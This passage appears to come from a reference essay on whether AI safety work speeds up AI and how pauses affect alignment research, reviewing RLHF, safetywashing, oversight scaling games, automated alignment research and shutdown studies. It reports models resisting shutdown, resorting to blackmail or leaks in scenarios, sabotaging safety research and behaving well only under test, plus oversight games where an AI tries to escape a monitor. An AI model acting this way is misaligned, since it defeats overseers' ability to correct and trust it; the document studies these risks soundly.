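The lack of a ban is weak evidence against accident leveraging, because laws and treaties take time. Suppose that under one theory, incidents like these have an even chance of eventually producing a binding limit, but only a tenth of such limits arrive within five months. The chance of having no limit by December is then 95%. Under a rival theory, in which such incidents never produce limits, it is 100%. Someone who initially found the two theories equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 49%.

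The proposals are also weak evidence in its favour. Support for regulation was growing before 21 July, and AI-run research, Astra's hacking abilities and Coxon's resignation all added to it. Nobody can observe a 2026 in which the agents stayed inside their test environments and nothing else changed. The executives' explanations of their motives help only a little, because they also had to reassure investors, regulators and employees.

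OpenAI stopped certain research runs immediately after the incident, and Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure, so the incidents caused some prevention work. Their effect on legislation is much harder to isolate, and researchers may still disagree about it decades from now, as they do about the effect of Three Mile Island.

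## When safety work makes AI more powerful

Preventing accidents can weaken restraint by keeping people from seeing a danger. Alignment and oversight research can also weaken it by helping companies build stronger AI sooner. A safety technique may make AI sell better, and the income helps pay for the next model. A system that seems safe gives its owners a reason to scale it up. People may also need to build one very capable AI system to help them supervise another.

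Any of these would leave less time to organise a ban and more businesses with a reason to oppose one. Whether the research is still worth doing depends on what it achieves. Under the formula for the risk of doom, the alignment fan should accept losing up to about 1.6 points of restraint for each point of alignment gained, and the restraint fan no more than about 0.9.

### A safety technique that helped sell a chatbot

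Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example of a safety technique with commercial value. People compare several answers from a model and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will like, and the developer then trains the original model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This lets people train AI towards goals they can recognise but can't easily write down. OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, which UBS estimated had 100 million monthly users two months after launch.

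In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution, and that other people would have developed RLHF sooner or later. He also argued that holding it back would have led the public to underestimate AI for longer, so that progress came later but more abruptly. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

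A commenter thought this far too low, arguing that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano gave more of the credit to the free, simple chat interface and to the fact that few people had noticed how good language models already were. He estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later.

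If RLHF caused the whole four-week speedup, and each extra year before dangerous AI arrives adds five points to the chance of a ban, then RLHF lowered that chance by about 0.4 points. To make up for that, it needed to raise alignment's chance of success by about a quarter of a point on the alignment fan's estimates, or a little under half a point on the restraint fan's. That seems a low bar for a technique that other alignment methods build on. The calculation leaves out any lasting effect on the race between companies, which the commenter thought could be much larger. It also leaves out a possible benefit to restraint, since ChatGPT alerted many people who had paid no attention to AI.

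Christiano's point that others would have developed RLHF anyway helps his case less than it may appear to, because if it reduces the harm his work did, it also reduces the benefit. When a reader made a similar objection, he replied that doing something sooner still matters, but that applies to the harm from accelerating AI as well as to the safety benefit.

### Whether safety scores rise with capability

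Christiano was judging a single technique. Later studies have examined whether common measures of safety differ much from measures of general capability. If they don't, a company can train a bigger model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues named their 2024 paper, *Safetywashing*, after this practice. They scored several dozen models on capability, using tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and then checked how closely the models' safety scores tracked their capability scores.

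Scores on several safety tests rose closely with general capability. The correlation was 0.79 for a test of how much people would like a model's answers, and 0.82 for a test of whether it recognises ordinary moral considerations. Capability tests correlate with each other at about 0.68 on average, so by this standard both are capability tests. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, got worse as models became more capable.

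Newer work has mostly examined what models do when they have a reason to misbehave. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by first finding out what a model believes and then pressuring it to say something else. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but were not reliably more honest, and none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no relationship between a model's general quality and its tendency to choose unsafe actions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) reported that models with more knowledge were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios.

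| What the test rewards | Correlation with capability | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | +0.79 | Ren and colleagues |
| Recognising moral considerations | +0.82 | Ren and colleagues |
| Not flattering the user | −0.67 | Ren and colleagues |
| Not choosing unsafe actions | +0.10 | *PropensityBench* |
| Not using blackmail or leaking secrets | −0.44 | Wang and colleagues |

The studies used different models and different measures of capability, so the signs of their results are more informative than the exact sizes. Small samples can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues first found a strong trade-off between two kinds of safety among seven models (−0.64), but it vanished when they tested eighteen (+0.02).

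Still, there is a fairly consistent difference between what a model knows and how it behaves. Making a model more knowledgeable or more pleasing is hard to distinguish from making it more capable. Stopping it from lying or blackmailing people seems to take separate work, which is less likely to be relabeled capability research. That work can still have commercial value, because customers will pay for an agent that doesn't leak their files, even if this takes no extra intelligence.

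### The climber and the chalk

Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025), argue that safety measures may be dangerous even if they work as intended. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so handing it to her turns a few broken bones into a probable death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

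1. AI will certainly suffer a safety failure.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

A failure here means an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. That makes the first premise easier to accept than a prediction of extinction, since someone who thinks humanity will survive could still expect such an event. The second premise allows for luck. A falling climber might land on pillows or on spikes, but a higher fall is still worse on average. The third premise separates AI from most technologies. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't lead anyone to make more dangerous scalpels, whereas companies will probably keep building stronger AI as long as nothing goes badly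 wrong.

Halving the yearly chance of an AI failure can double the expected harm from the first one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a failure this year would kill 10,000 people, and that the toll rises by 20% a year as AI becomes more powerful. Safety measures cut the yearly chance of a failure from 50% to 25%. On average, the first failure then comes in the fourth year instead of the second. Averaged over all the possible dates, it kills 25,000 people with the measures and 12,500 without them.

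Counting later failures as well gives a quite different result. If AI keeps getting more powerful at the same rate whether or not it fails, the measures halve the expected number of deaths every year. If each failure returns AI to its original level, deaths average 6,250 a year with or without the measures, but if the death toll rose faster than 20% a year, the measures would increase average deaths. The comparison between 12,500 and 25,000 deaths is decisive only if the first failure ends development permanently. The argument therefore depends, like the Crucial Scenario, on early accidents setting AI back a long way.

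This creates a problem for Cappelen and Hawthorne, who also co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*. A mild early failure does less damage, but according to that paper it is also less likely to lead to a ban. In a footnote, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider the idea that a first failure with safety measures would be bad enough to end all climbing, while one without them would be too mild to do so. They call this somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

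### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss three replies. One comes from optimists, who deny that failure is inevitable. Making failures rarer isn't enough to support this reply, because a later failure does more harm. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. Suppose the measures in the example cut the annual risk to 25% in the first year and halved it every year after that. The chance of never having a failure would be about 58%, and the expected toll of the first failure would be about 5,000, compared with 12,500 without any measures.

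The paper gives three reasons to doubt that safety can keep improving like this. The first, which it calls "bottlenecking", is the familiar point that safeguards depend on fallible people and devices. The second is a "perfection barrier", meaning that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as hitting the inner tenth of a dartboard's bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Doing damage requires no such precision. The third is "equilibrium fluctuation". AI may help improve safety, but the same AI can do harm, and if the two effects are evenly matched, chance will sometimes put harm ahead. One such moment could be enough for a catastrophe.

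Bottlenecking is the most serious of these for anyone who wants humanity to last thousands of years. If fallible people and equipment keep the annual risk from falling below 1%, the chance of avoiding failure for a thousand years is at most about one in 23,000. However, the paper doesn't show that the risk has such a minimum. It also assumes that the danger keeps growing, but that growth would end if AI stopped improving.

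People who favour mitigation accept that AI will fail but try to limit the damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose to do through resilience. The paper argues that mitigation relies on fallible people and equipment, and that harm is usually harder to undo than to cause, with deaths impossible to undo. Mitigation may also delay failures, or make both very early and very late ones more likely, and the late failures could do enough extra damage to outweigh the benefit.

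The paper concedes that handles fixed to the cliff might reduce the harm from a fall even though they would help the climber go higher, because she could grab them as she fell. Some safety work is probably like this. If hospitals can run without AI and laboratories can produce vaccines quickly, an AI failure does less damage, however powerful the system.

Holists object to judging safety by the first failure alone. Some hope people will learn from that failure, and others hope AI's benefits will outweigh the disasters. A third group compares AI to a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. If nobody can save the town or the city, it would be absurd to let the village be destroyed just to make the first attack smaller.

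Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that lessons from one failure may come too slowly to prevent the next, and that nobody can be confident AI's benefits will outweigh a catastrophe. They agree that one should save the village if the other attacks will happen either way. But preventing small AI disasters could bring the large one closer, because AI that seems safe will attract more funding, which will speed up progress towards dangerous AI.

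They don't estimate the size of this effect, which surely varies from one safety measure to another. It should be large where safety concerns are holding a company back. For example, under a rule like OpenAI's commitment to pause at a critical level of capability, better safeguards can shorten the pause. The effect should be small where investors had not expected a disaster.

An obvious objection is that the argument overlooks halting AI development. A halt is also a safety measure, but like telling the climber to come down, it doesn't add to the height of a fall. Many of the people who most fear AI want a halt. The paper's third premise doesn't hold for a halt, so the argument gives no reason to oppose one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne do mention that humanity might choose not to build very powerful AI, and they list a ban on some kinds of research among the policies their argument might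 support. The argument is a better case for restraint than against safety work in general.

### Supervising strong AI with strong AI

People can't easily check the work of a system that is much more capable than they are. Scalable oversight is meant to solve this by having weaker, trusted AI systems supervise stronger ones. A stronger system that passes inspection can then help supervise an even stronger one. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count this as part of the oversight story and suggest estimating its chances from the record of existing techniques.

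*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) provides some of that record. It describes four games between language models in which one side, the "Guard", tries to catch or stop the other, "Houdini". In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for a hidden flaw in a program. In Wargames, an AI monitor tries to stop another AI from escaping a fictional company.

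The researchers rated each model on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the Guard has rating G and Houdini has rating H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A player rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins about one game in eleven. The researchers rated each model separately as Guard and as Houdini, then compared these ratings with its general Elo rating from a public leaderboard. They used the trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first trusted overseer in general ability. They allowed for a chain of intermediate overseers and chose the best number of steps.

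| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks by far the best, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The other figures are far too low to be reassuring, and they fall as the gap widens. A chain works only if every step succeeds, so even a chain of five steps that each succeed 90% of the time would work only 59% of the time.

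These were simple games, and the researchers told models to be deceptive instead of studying models that had become deceptive on their own. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often oversight of a real superhuman system would fail, but better evidence of what makes oversight easier. General ability helped the Guard more than it helped Houdini in Debate, Mafia and Wargames, but it helped Houdini more in Backdoor Code, mainly because stronger models were better at producing a flaw that worked.

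Engels and colleagues also work out how long control would last if people had to repeat the whole process at regular intervals. With one round a year and a 1% chance of disastrous failure in each, the chance of still being in control falls to a half after about 69 years. For control to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the failure rate would need to be about 0.07% per round.

An overseer closer in ability to the system it supervises will usually do better. In a game that favours neither side, narrowing the ability gap from 400 points to 200 raises the Guard's chance of winning from 9% to 24%. Oversight therefore gives people a reason to build very capable trusted models, which could also do other work. A ban that stopped people from building the next dangerous system might also keep them from building a better overseer.

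Scalable oversight may even remove an obstacle to building stronger AI by supplying better feedback than ordinary people can give. Ren and colleagues describe the argument that developers will eventually need such feedback to continue training more capable systems. Scores on two sets of questions that researchers often use in oversight experiments also correlated with general capability, at 0.78 and 0.89, so improving a model's answers to them is easily mistaken for progress on oversight. This is a reason to judge the research by whether it catches deception rather than by whether the models become more accurate.

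### AI that does alignment research

AI systems can also do safety research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them make the next, more capable AI safe. It might run alignment experiments, forecast risks or secure computers against attack. He thinks that if only the first loop benefits from AI labour, people could soon have systems they can't control.

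Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet able to disempower humanity. He wants this period to last as long as possible, so he thinks restraint complements using AI for safety. AI might also aid restraint by finding deals that rivals can accept or designing better ways to verify a treaty. But he warns that a plan to race until the last safe moment and then stop invites scepticism about whether anyone will stop.

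Some people reject the approach because they expect AI labour to be unhelpful or unsafe until humans have made radical progress on alignment. MIRI's leaders, as Carlsmith understands them, think that even this progress would require people with enhanced intelligence, and therefore a long global pause. Carlsmith considers it foolish to give up such a powerful tool before seriously trying to use it.

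There has been some progress since he wrote. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes using language models to do research on scalable oversight. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods and data to correct ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the faults and largely preserved the models' general capability. This is encouraging because it shows AI can improve safety without making a model more powerful. But public tests could already measure all ten faults, so the AI systems had a score to aim at. They would have no such score when working on a hostile system that behaves well whenever somebody is testing it.

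AI labour is also entering research unrelated to safety. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI is worried about the same trend. In a post on 6 September, it reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from agents for every day of their own. An agent that can run experiments is at least as useful for building a stronger model as for making one safe. In a second post the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). He called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

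Suppose that, without help from AI, researchers would take five years to build AI that could destroy humanity and ten years to learn how to align it. Dangerous AI would arrive with alignment half solved. If AI doubled the speed of both kinds of research, dangerous AI would arrive in two and a half years, with alignment still half solved and half as much time to negotiate a ban. For alignment to be ready in time, AI would have to speed up alignment research at least twice as much as it speeds up capability research.

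That may be difficult if people have to check the results. Suppose two of the ten years are work that only people can do, such as deciding whether a proof of safety assumes the right things. If dangerous AI is two and a half years away, AI has six months to finish the other eight years' work, so it has to work sixteen times as fast as people. If a slowdown kept capability research at its original speed, AI would have three years and would need to work less than three times as fast as people. Some restraint therefore makes automated alignment research much more promising, even for people who don't expect a lasting ban.

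Doing alignment research faster also doesn't help if the research is bad. Carlsmith worries that people may fail to get AI to do alignment research as well as it can, or to evaluate what it produces. AI systems with goals of their own might do good capability research while sabotaging safety research. Systems good enough to help with alignment might already be able to seize power. Companies also have to devote enough AI labour to safety, even though each hour an agent spends on alignment is an hour it could have spent on a product.

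### The price of being able to switch AI off

Some safety techniques make AI less useful, and researchers call the lost performance a safety tax. Thorstad (2026) gives an example in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drawn from work on agents that accept being switched off. The shutdown problem is to build an agent that stops when people ask it to, doesn't try to prevent them from asking, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that can achieve more by running for longer may have a reason to resist shutdown.

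Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried to remove this reason by training agents to be neutral about how long they run. Their agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button that postpones shutdown. An ordinary agent learns to press the button whenever doing so earns it more coins. A neutral agent chooses at random between a short run and a long one, then collects as many coins as it can in that time.

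Thorstad points out that there is no limit to how many coins this can waste. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields a hundred, a neutral agent that chooses each half the time collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects a hundred. With two equally likely lengths, the neutral agent loses at most half of what it could have earned, but with ten it could lose up to nine tenths. Few companies would buy an agent that stopped halfway through valuable work for no reason.

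Thorstad doubts that this tax is justified, because there is little evidence that AI would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. In the most thorough experiment he discusses, three of thirteen models usually avoided a shutdown that would have interrupted a set of mathematics problems. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of avoidance to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested by making the instructions clearer. These results suggest that some of the resistance came from confusion about the task. They are less reassuring about a future system that understands the request and has its own reasons to refuse. A large tax might be justified for such a system.

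A technique with a high safety tax makes AI less useful, so it won't increase sales, attract investors or help build the next model. That is an advantage for people who favour restraint, but it also means a company in a race is unlikely to adopt the technique voluntarily. RLHF, by contrast, spread easily because it made products better. Getting companies to build agents that are indifferent to being switched off may take a law that applies to every competitor, and an international agreement if foreign companies would otherwise win their customers. Techniques with a high safety tax may therefore depend more than others on governments' ability to restrain AI.

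The tax could also matter after powerful AI exists. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a future in which aligned and misaligned superintelligent systems bargain over the world's resources. If alignment makes a system less capable, the aligned systems will have less bargaining power, and humanity may get a smaller share or nothing.

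## What a pause does to alignment research

Many supporters of a pause in AI development want it to be temporary, giving alignment research time to catch up so that people can build powerful AI more safely later. Whether this works depends on how much alignment research people finish before dangerous AI arrives. A pause can increase that amount, but it can also reduce it, because alignment researchers mostly study models that companies build to sell. They also rely on those companies' money and chips and, increasingly, on the models themselves as research assistants.

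### What researchers would lose and gain

Opponents of a pause point to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. At the time, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI system to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments with simple learning programs. MIRI, which led much of the theoretical work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. If alignment research needs capable systems to study, pausing AI development would stall it too.

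The comparison overstates the loss. A pause that began in late 2026 would leave researchers with models that had already devised ways to reduce deception and sycophancy, and whose own faults nobody fully understood. Researchers would still have plenty to study in these models while they went without new ones. Losing better research assistants may matter more. If each generation of models does alignment research better than the last, a pause also delays that improvement.

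A pause could also reduce funding for alignment research. AI companies pay for much of this research out of sales and investment, and if a pause frightened investors, the companies might first cut work that earns nothing. A short delay apparently needn't frighten investors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced in November 2026 that it had put off training its next model. But investors who welcome a six-week delay might react differently to a year without new products.

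A pause by careful companies alone could also let less careful ones take the lead. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrated this with a company that estimates an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds superintelligence quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. On those figures, a pause that made a competitor 25 percentage points more likely to finish first would lower the chance of a good outcome by five percentage points. The reasoning is sound if the company is right about itself, but every company in the race can believe the same about itself, in which case none would pause.

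Amodei concedes in his November essay that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks the lead is still worth having because other companies copy the leader's safety practices, partly to compete for recruits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this influence doesn't justify the speedup if even the leader's practices fall far short of what safety requires.

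The main benefit of a pause is time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) argues that time matters even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment work, because they also need enough time to finish it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself. A pause can also free engineers and chips that would otherwise have gone into training the next model.

However, companies have to use those resources. After temporary slowdowns in the summer of 2026, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. A pause does little for alignment research if engineers spend it preparing the next training run.

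### When the gain exceeds the loss

A simple formula, original to this reference, combines these effects. Suppose a pause lasts d months and postpones dangerous AI by αd months, where α is 1 if the whole world stops and close to 0 if only one company does. During the pause, alignment research runs at a fraction f of its normal speed.

Without the pause, dangerous AI would arrive in T months, and researchers would have done T months of work by then. With the pause, they have T + αd months. They work at speed f for d of those months and at full speed for the rest, so the work they finish is

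fd + (T + αd − d) = T + d(f + α − 1)

The pause therefore changes the amount of alignment research by d(f + α − 1) months, and it helps when f + α is greater than 1. Progress towards dangerous AI continues at 1 − α of its normal speed during the pause, so this condition means that a pause helps alignment if it slows alignment research less than it slows progress towards dangerous AI.

| Twelve-month pause | α | f | Change in alignment research |
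|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 1 | 0.7 | 8.4 months gained |
| Worldwide, with research badly disrupted | 1 | 0.2 | 2.4 months gained |
| One company | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.4 months lost |
| One company, with staff moved to alignment | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.6 months gained |

A worldwide pause that holds is worth having even if it makes alignment research much slower, because researchers would still make some progress in the extra time. If the argument from the years before GPT-3 is right, the gain is smaller, but it can become a loss only if the damage outlasts the pause. For example, if experienced researchers left the field and alignment work ran at 90% of normal speed for two years after the pause, the field would lose another 2.4 months of normal progress.

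If only one company pauses, f has to describe alignment research everywhere, not only at that company. If the company does a third of the world's alignment research and its research slows to 70% of its usual pace, the field slows only to 90%. With α at 0.1, the pause then makes no difference.

Who leads could easily matter more than the research lost. If each month of research adds half a percentage point to alignment's chance of success, losing 2.4 months raises the alignment fan's risk of doom by about half a point. The commenter's figures imply a rise of five points, about ten times as much, if a less careful rival gains ground. A company thinking of pausing alone should therefore worry more about who will overtake it than about the research it will lose.

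A pause might also become an AI winter, a slump like those of the 1970s and 1980s, when funding for AI research collapsed. If a one-year pause turned into a three-year winter, with alignment research running at 30% of its normal speed, researchers would do the equivalent of 10.8 months' normal work. If progress towards dangerous AI stopped completely, alignment research would gain those 10.8 months. If that progress continued at half speed, it would advance by 18 months, and alignment research would fall 7.2 months further behind. A winter would therefore hurt alignment only if safety work shrank more than dangerous work did, which could happen if governments kept paying for military AI while private money for safety ran out.

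### Pausing late

The formula treats a month of research as equally productive whenever it comes. But if better AI models speed up alignment research, a pause is worth more when the models are already good.

Suppose dangerous AI is three years away and alignment research doubles in speed each year. Researchers would do one unit of work in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, or seven in all. A worldwide year-long pause during the first year would hold models at that year's level and add one more unit, while the same pause at the end of the third year would add four.

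A company pausing alone has a similar reason to wait. It can pause for only about as long as its lead over competitors lasts, and Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If it uses up its lead now, it will have none left for a later pause, when better models could make those months more productive.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case for pausing late. He considers only what would be best for people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that safe superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by curing diseases and reversing ageing. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence immediately or never, launching would give them a longer life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone immediately.

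Few people would accept that gamble, and Bostrom discusses versions in which people value extra years less once they already expect many. He also drops the assumption that the launch must happen now or never. If safety research lowers the risk each year, waiting may be better, but people die in the meantime. In his basic version, another year's wait is worthwhile, roughly, if the proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the share of people who die that year.

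Bostrom's figures seem to overstate the harm of waiting. At a constant death rate that gives people 40 more years on average, 2.5% of them die each year. But Bostrom puts current deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At 2.5%, a year's wait would have to raise the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82% to be worthwhile. At 0.8%, an increase to about 80.6% would be enough. The true death rate would climb as today's population aged, but the lower figure is closer for the delays of a few years at issue here. People who also care about future generations have reason to wait even longer. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found that, on this view, even very long delays can be justified if they reduce the risk of extinction.

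His argument about timing still holds after this correction, because it depends on when safety research goes fastest. Researchers have to guess how artificial general intelligence (AGI) will work until companies build it. After that, researchers can study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use its help. Bostrom expects safety research to progress very rapidly for the first weeks or months after AGI is built, fast for perhaps another year, at about the pre-AGI rate for several years, and then very slowly. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to pause for a few months or years between building AGI and deploying it widely. In some, it is also best to reach AGI sooner than companies otherwise would. He calls this combination "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

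This plan assumes people can safely keep and study a system before deploying it. The agents' attacks of July 2026 count against that assumption, since they all happened during tests. A more capable system might do serious damage during the months when Bostrom hopes to learn most from it.

Detecting the danger would also be hard. In one version of Bostrom's model, developers run repeated safety tests, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk of causing catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk would pass four tests out of five on average, so a pass would leave much doubt about its safety even if the system did not change its behaviour for the test. A system that recognised tests and behaved well during them would pass nearly all of them, however dangerous it was, and these passes would encourage people to launch it early.

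Carlsmith distinguishes three "security factors" that help explain what a late pause requires. Safety progress is the ability to develop the next level of AI safely, risk evaluation is the ability to judge how dangerous that level would be, and capability restraint is the ability to slow or stop when safety requires it. The case for pausing late is mostly about safety progress, but a late pause would fail without the other two. People may miss the right moment if they can't tell how close they are to dangerous AI, or may be unable to stop if they have never prepared to.

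Carlsmith therefore wants to "build the brakes" before anyone needs them. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably restrain AI development a good deal as systems approached transformative power. He also asks opponents of restraint what they would do if humanity needed much more time to survive. He argues that if they admit this could happen and still reject restraint, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". This is a good argument for being able to stop, but it leaves open when to do so.

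In the three-year example, a late pause adds four times as much research as an early one, so aiming for the late pause makes sense if it is more than a quarter as likely to happen as the early one. But a person could aim for both, since a successful early pause would add one unit of work and leave the late pause still possible. The early pause would be worth having unless it reduced the chance of the late one by more than 25 percentage points.

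Bostrom fears that pausing too early might reduce that chance, because if nothing dramatic happens, people may decide that the pause was pointless and refuse to repeat it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the opposite in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious about negotiating a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

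Lifland favours this because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. On that view, the best reason to pause early is to make a longer international pause possible, and any research finished in the meantime is a bonus. Amodei seems more confident that careful companies can make the risk very small in the time a domestic slowdown would provide. So the dispute over when to pause depends partly on how much alignment research remains. Waiting makes sense to someone who expects the research to take six more months, but not to someone who expects it to take ten years, because negotiations for a pause that long would have to start now.

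### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay provides real figures for the formula. In his November essay, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.) He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

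Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The two judgements are compatible, because six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, but Anthropic stopped only one training run. Its other research and its competitors' research continued.

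Two to three days out of 42 means α is about 0.05 to 0.07, so the delay helped alignment if alignment research continued at more than about 95% of its normal speed. It probably did, since researchers still had all the existing models and had to wait only for the next one.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to projects such as alignment, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. If the extra staff made alignment research 10% faster for six weeks, they would add about 4 days of work, compared with 2.5 from the postponement. They would also keep contributing for as long as they stayed, whereas the postponement happens once. Moving people may therefore have helped alignment more than delaying the model, and a company can move people without a pause.

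Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. The suspicion is reasonable because a company can easily announce a delay that outsiders would struggle to verify. Outside evaluators with access to Anthropic's records could check how it used its chips during those six weeks.

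If Amodei is right that companies copy one another's good practices, the delay might also lead Anthropic's rivals to postpone their own training runs. Even then, α would stay well below 1 as long as all the companies continued the rest of their research, because better algorithms and better AI assistants would keep bringing dangerous AI closer.

### Waiting before using a new model

Amodei also proposed restricting the research directly, by requiring a company that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that applying the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

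Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). They estimated that the 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay can exceed a single wait because the rule applies to each successive model. It stays this short because researchers meanwhile use the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly worse. The 126-day delay is about a third of a year, whereas Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two".

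Still, 37 days is more than ten times the two or three days that Anthropic gained by postponing its training run. The wait is also better suited to alignment research. Nobody can study a new model while its training is postponed, but if a company trains the model and keeps it out of capability research, safety researchers can work with it first. This gives them a stronger system to study and perhaps a better assistant, while capability researchers have to use the old one. In the formula, f can then rise above 1 just as α rises above 0.

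How a pause affects alignment research depends on its exact wording. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a law under which a developer files a short digital fingerprint of each version of a model with an auditor. For a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps growing to 90, the developer may use that version only for safety testing. People could look for faults in the model during that period, but apparently could not use it for alignment research. Amodei's rule forbids only using the model to improve capabilities, so it could start on alignment research at once. His rule would help alignment research more, but it is harder to enforce because an agent told to make training more reliable may also make it more powerful.

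The same proposal would let developers keep training during the wait. Blocking training too, annawang argues, would encourage them to submit fewer versions for testing and create an overhang, a stock of better algorithms not yet in use. When training resumed, AI might improve in one large jump, leaving researchers less time to study the stages in between. Bostrom raises the same worry about longer pauses, during which both chips and algorithms could keep getting better. After the pause, an overhang cancels some of the time gained, so α for the pause is smaller than it seemed while the pause lasted.

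### Bans that leave alignment research alone

Longer restrictions could be selective too. Computing power is the easiest thing to restrict. Carlsmith points out that frontier AI relies on huge numbers of specialised chips from a narrow supply chain, which governments can count and control. A limit on the size of training runs would stop companies from building stronger models but leave researchers free to study existing ones, using the chips that the cancelled runs would have used.

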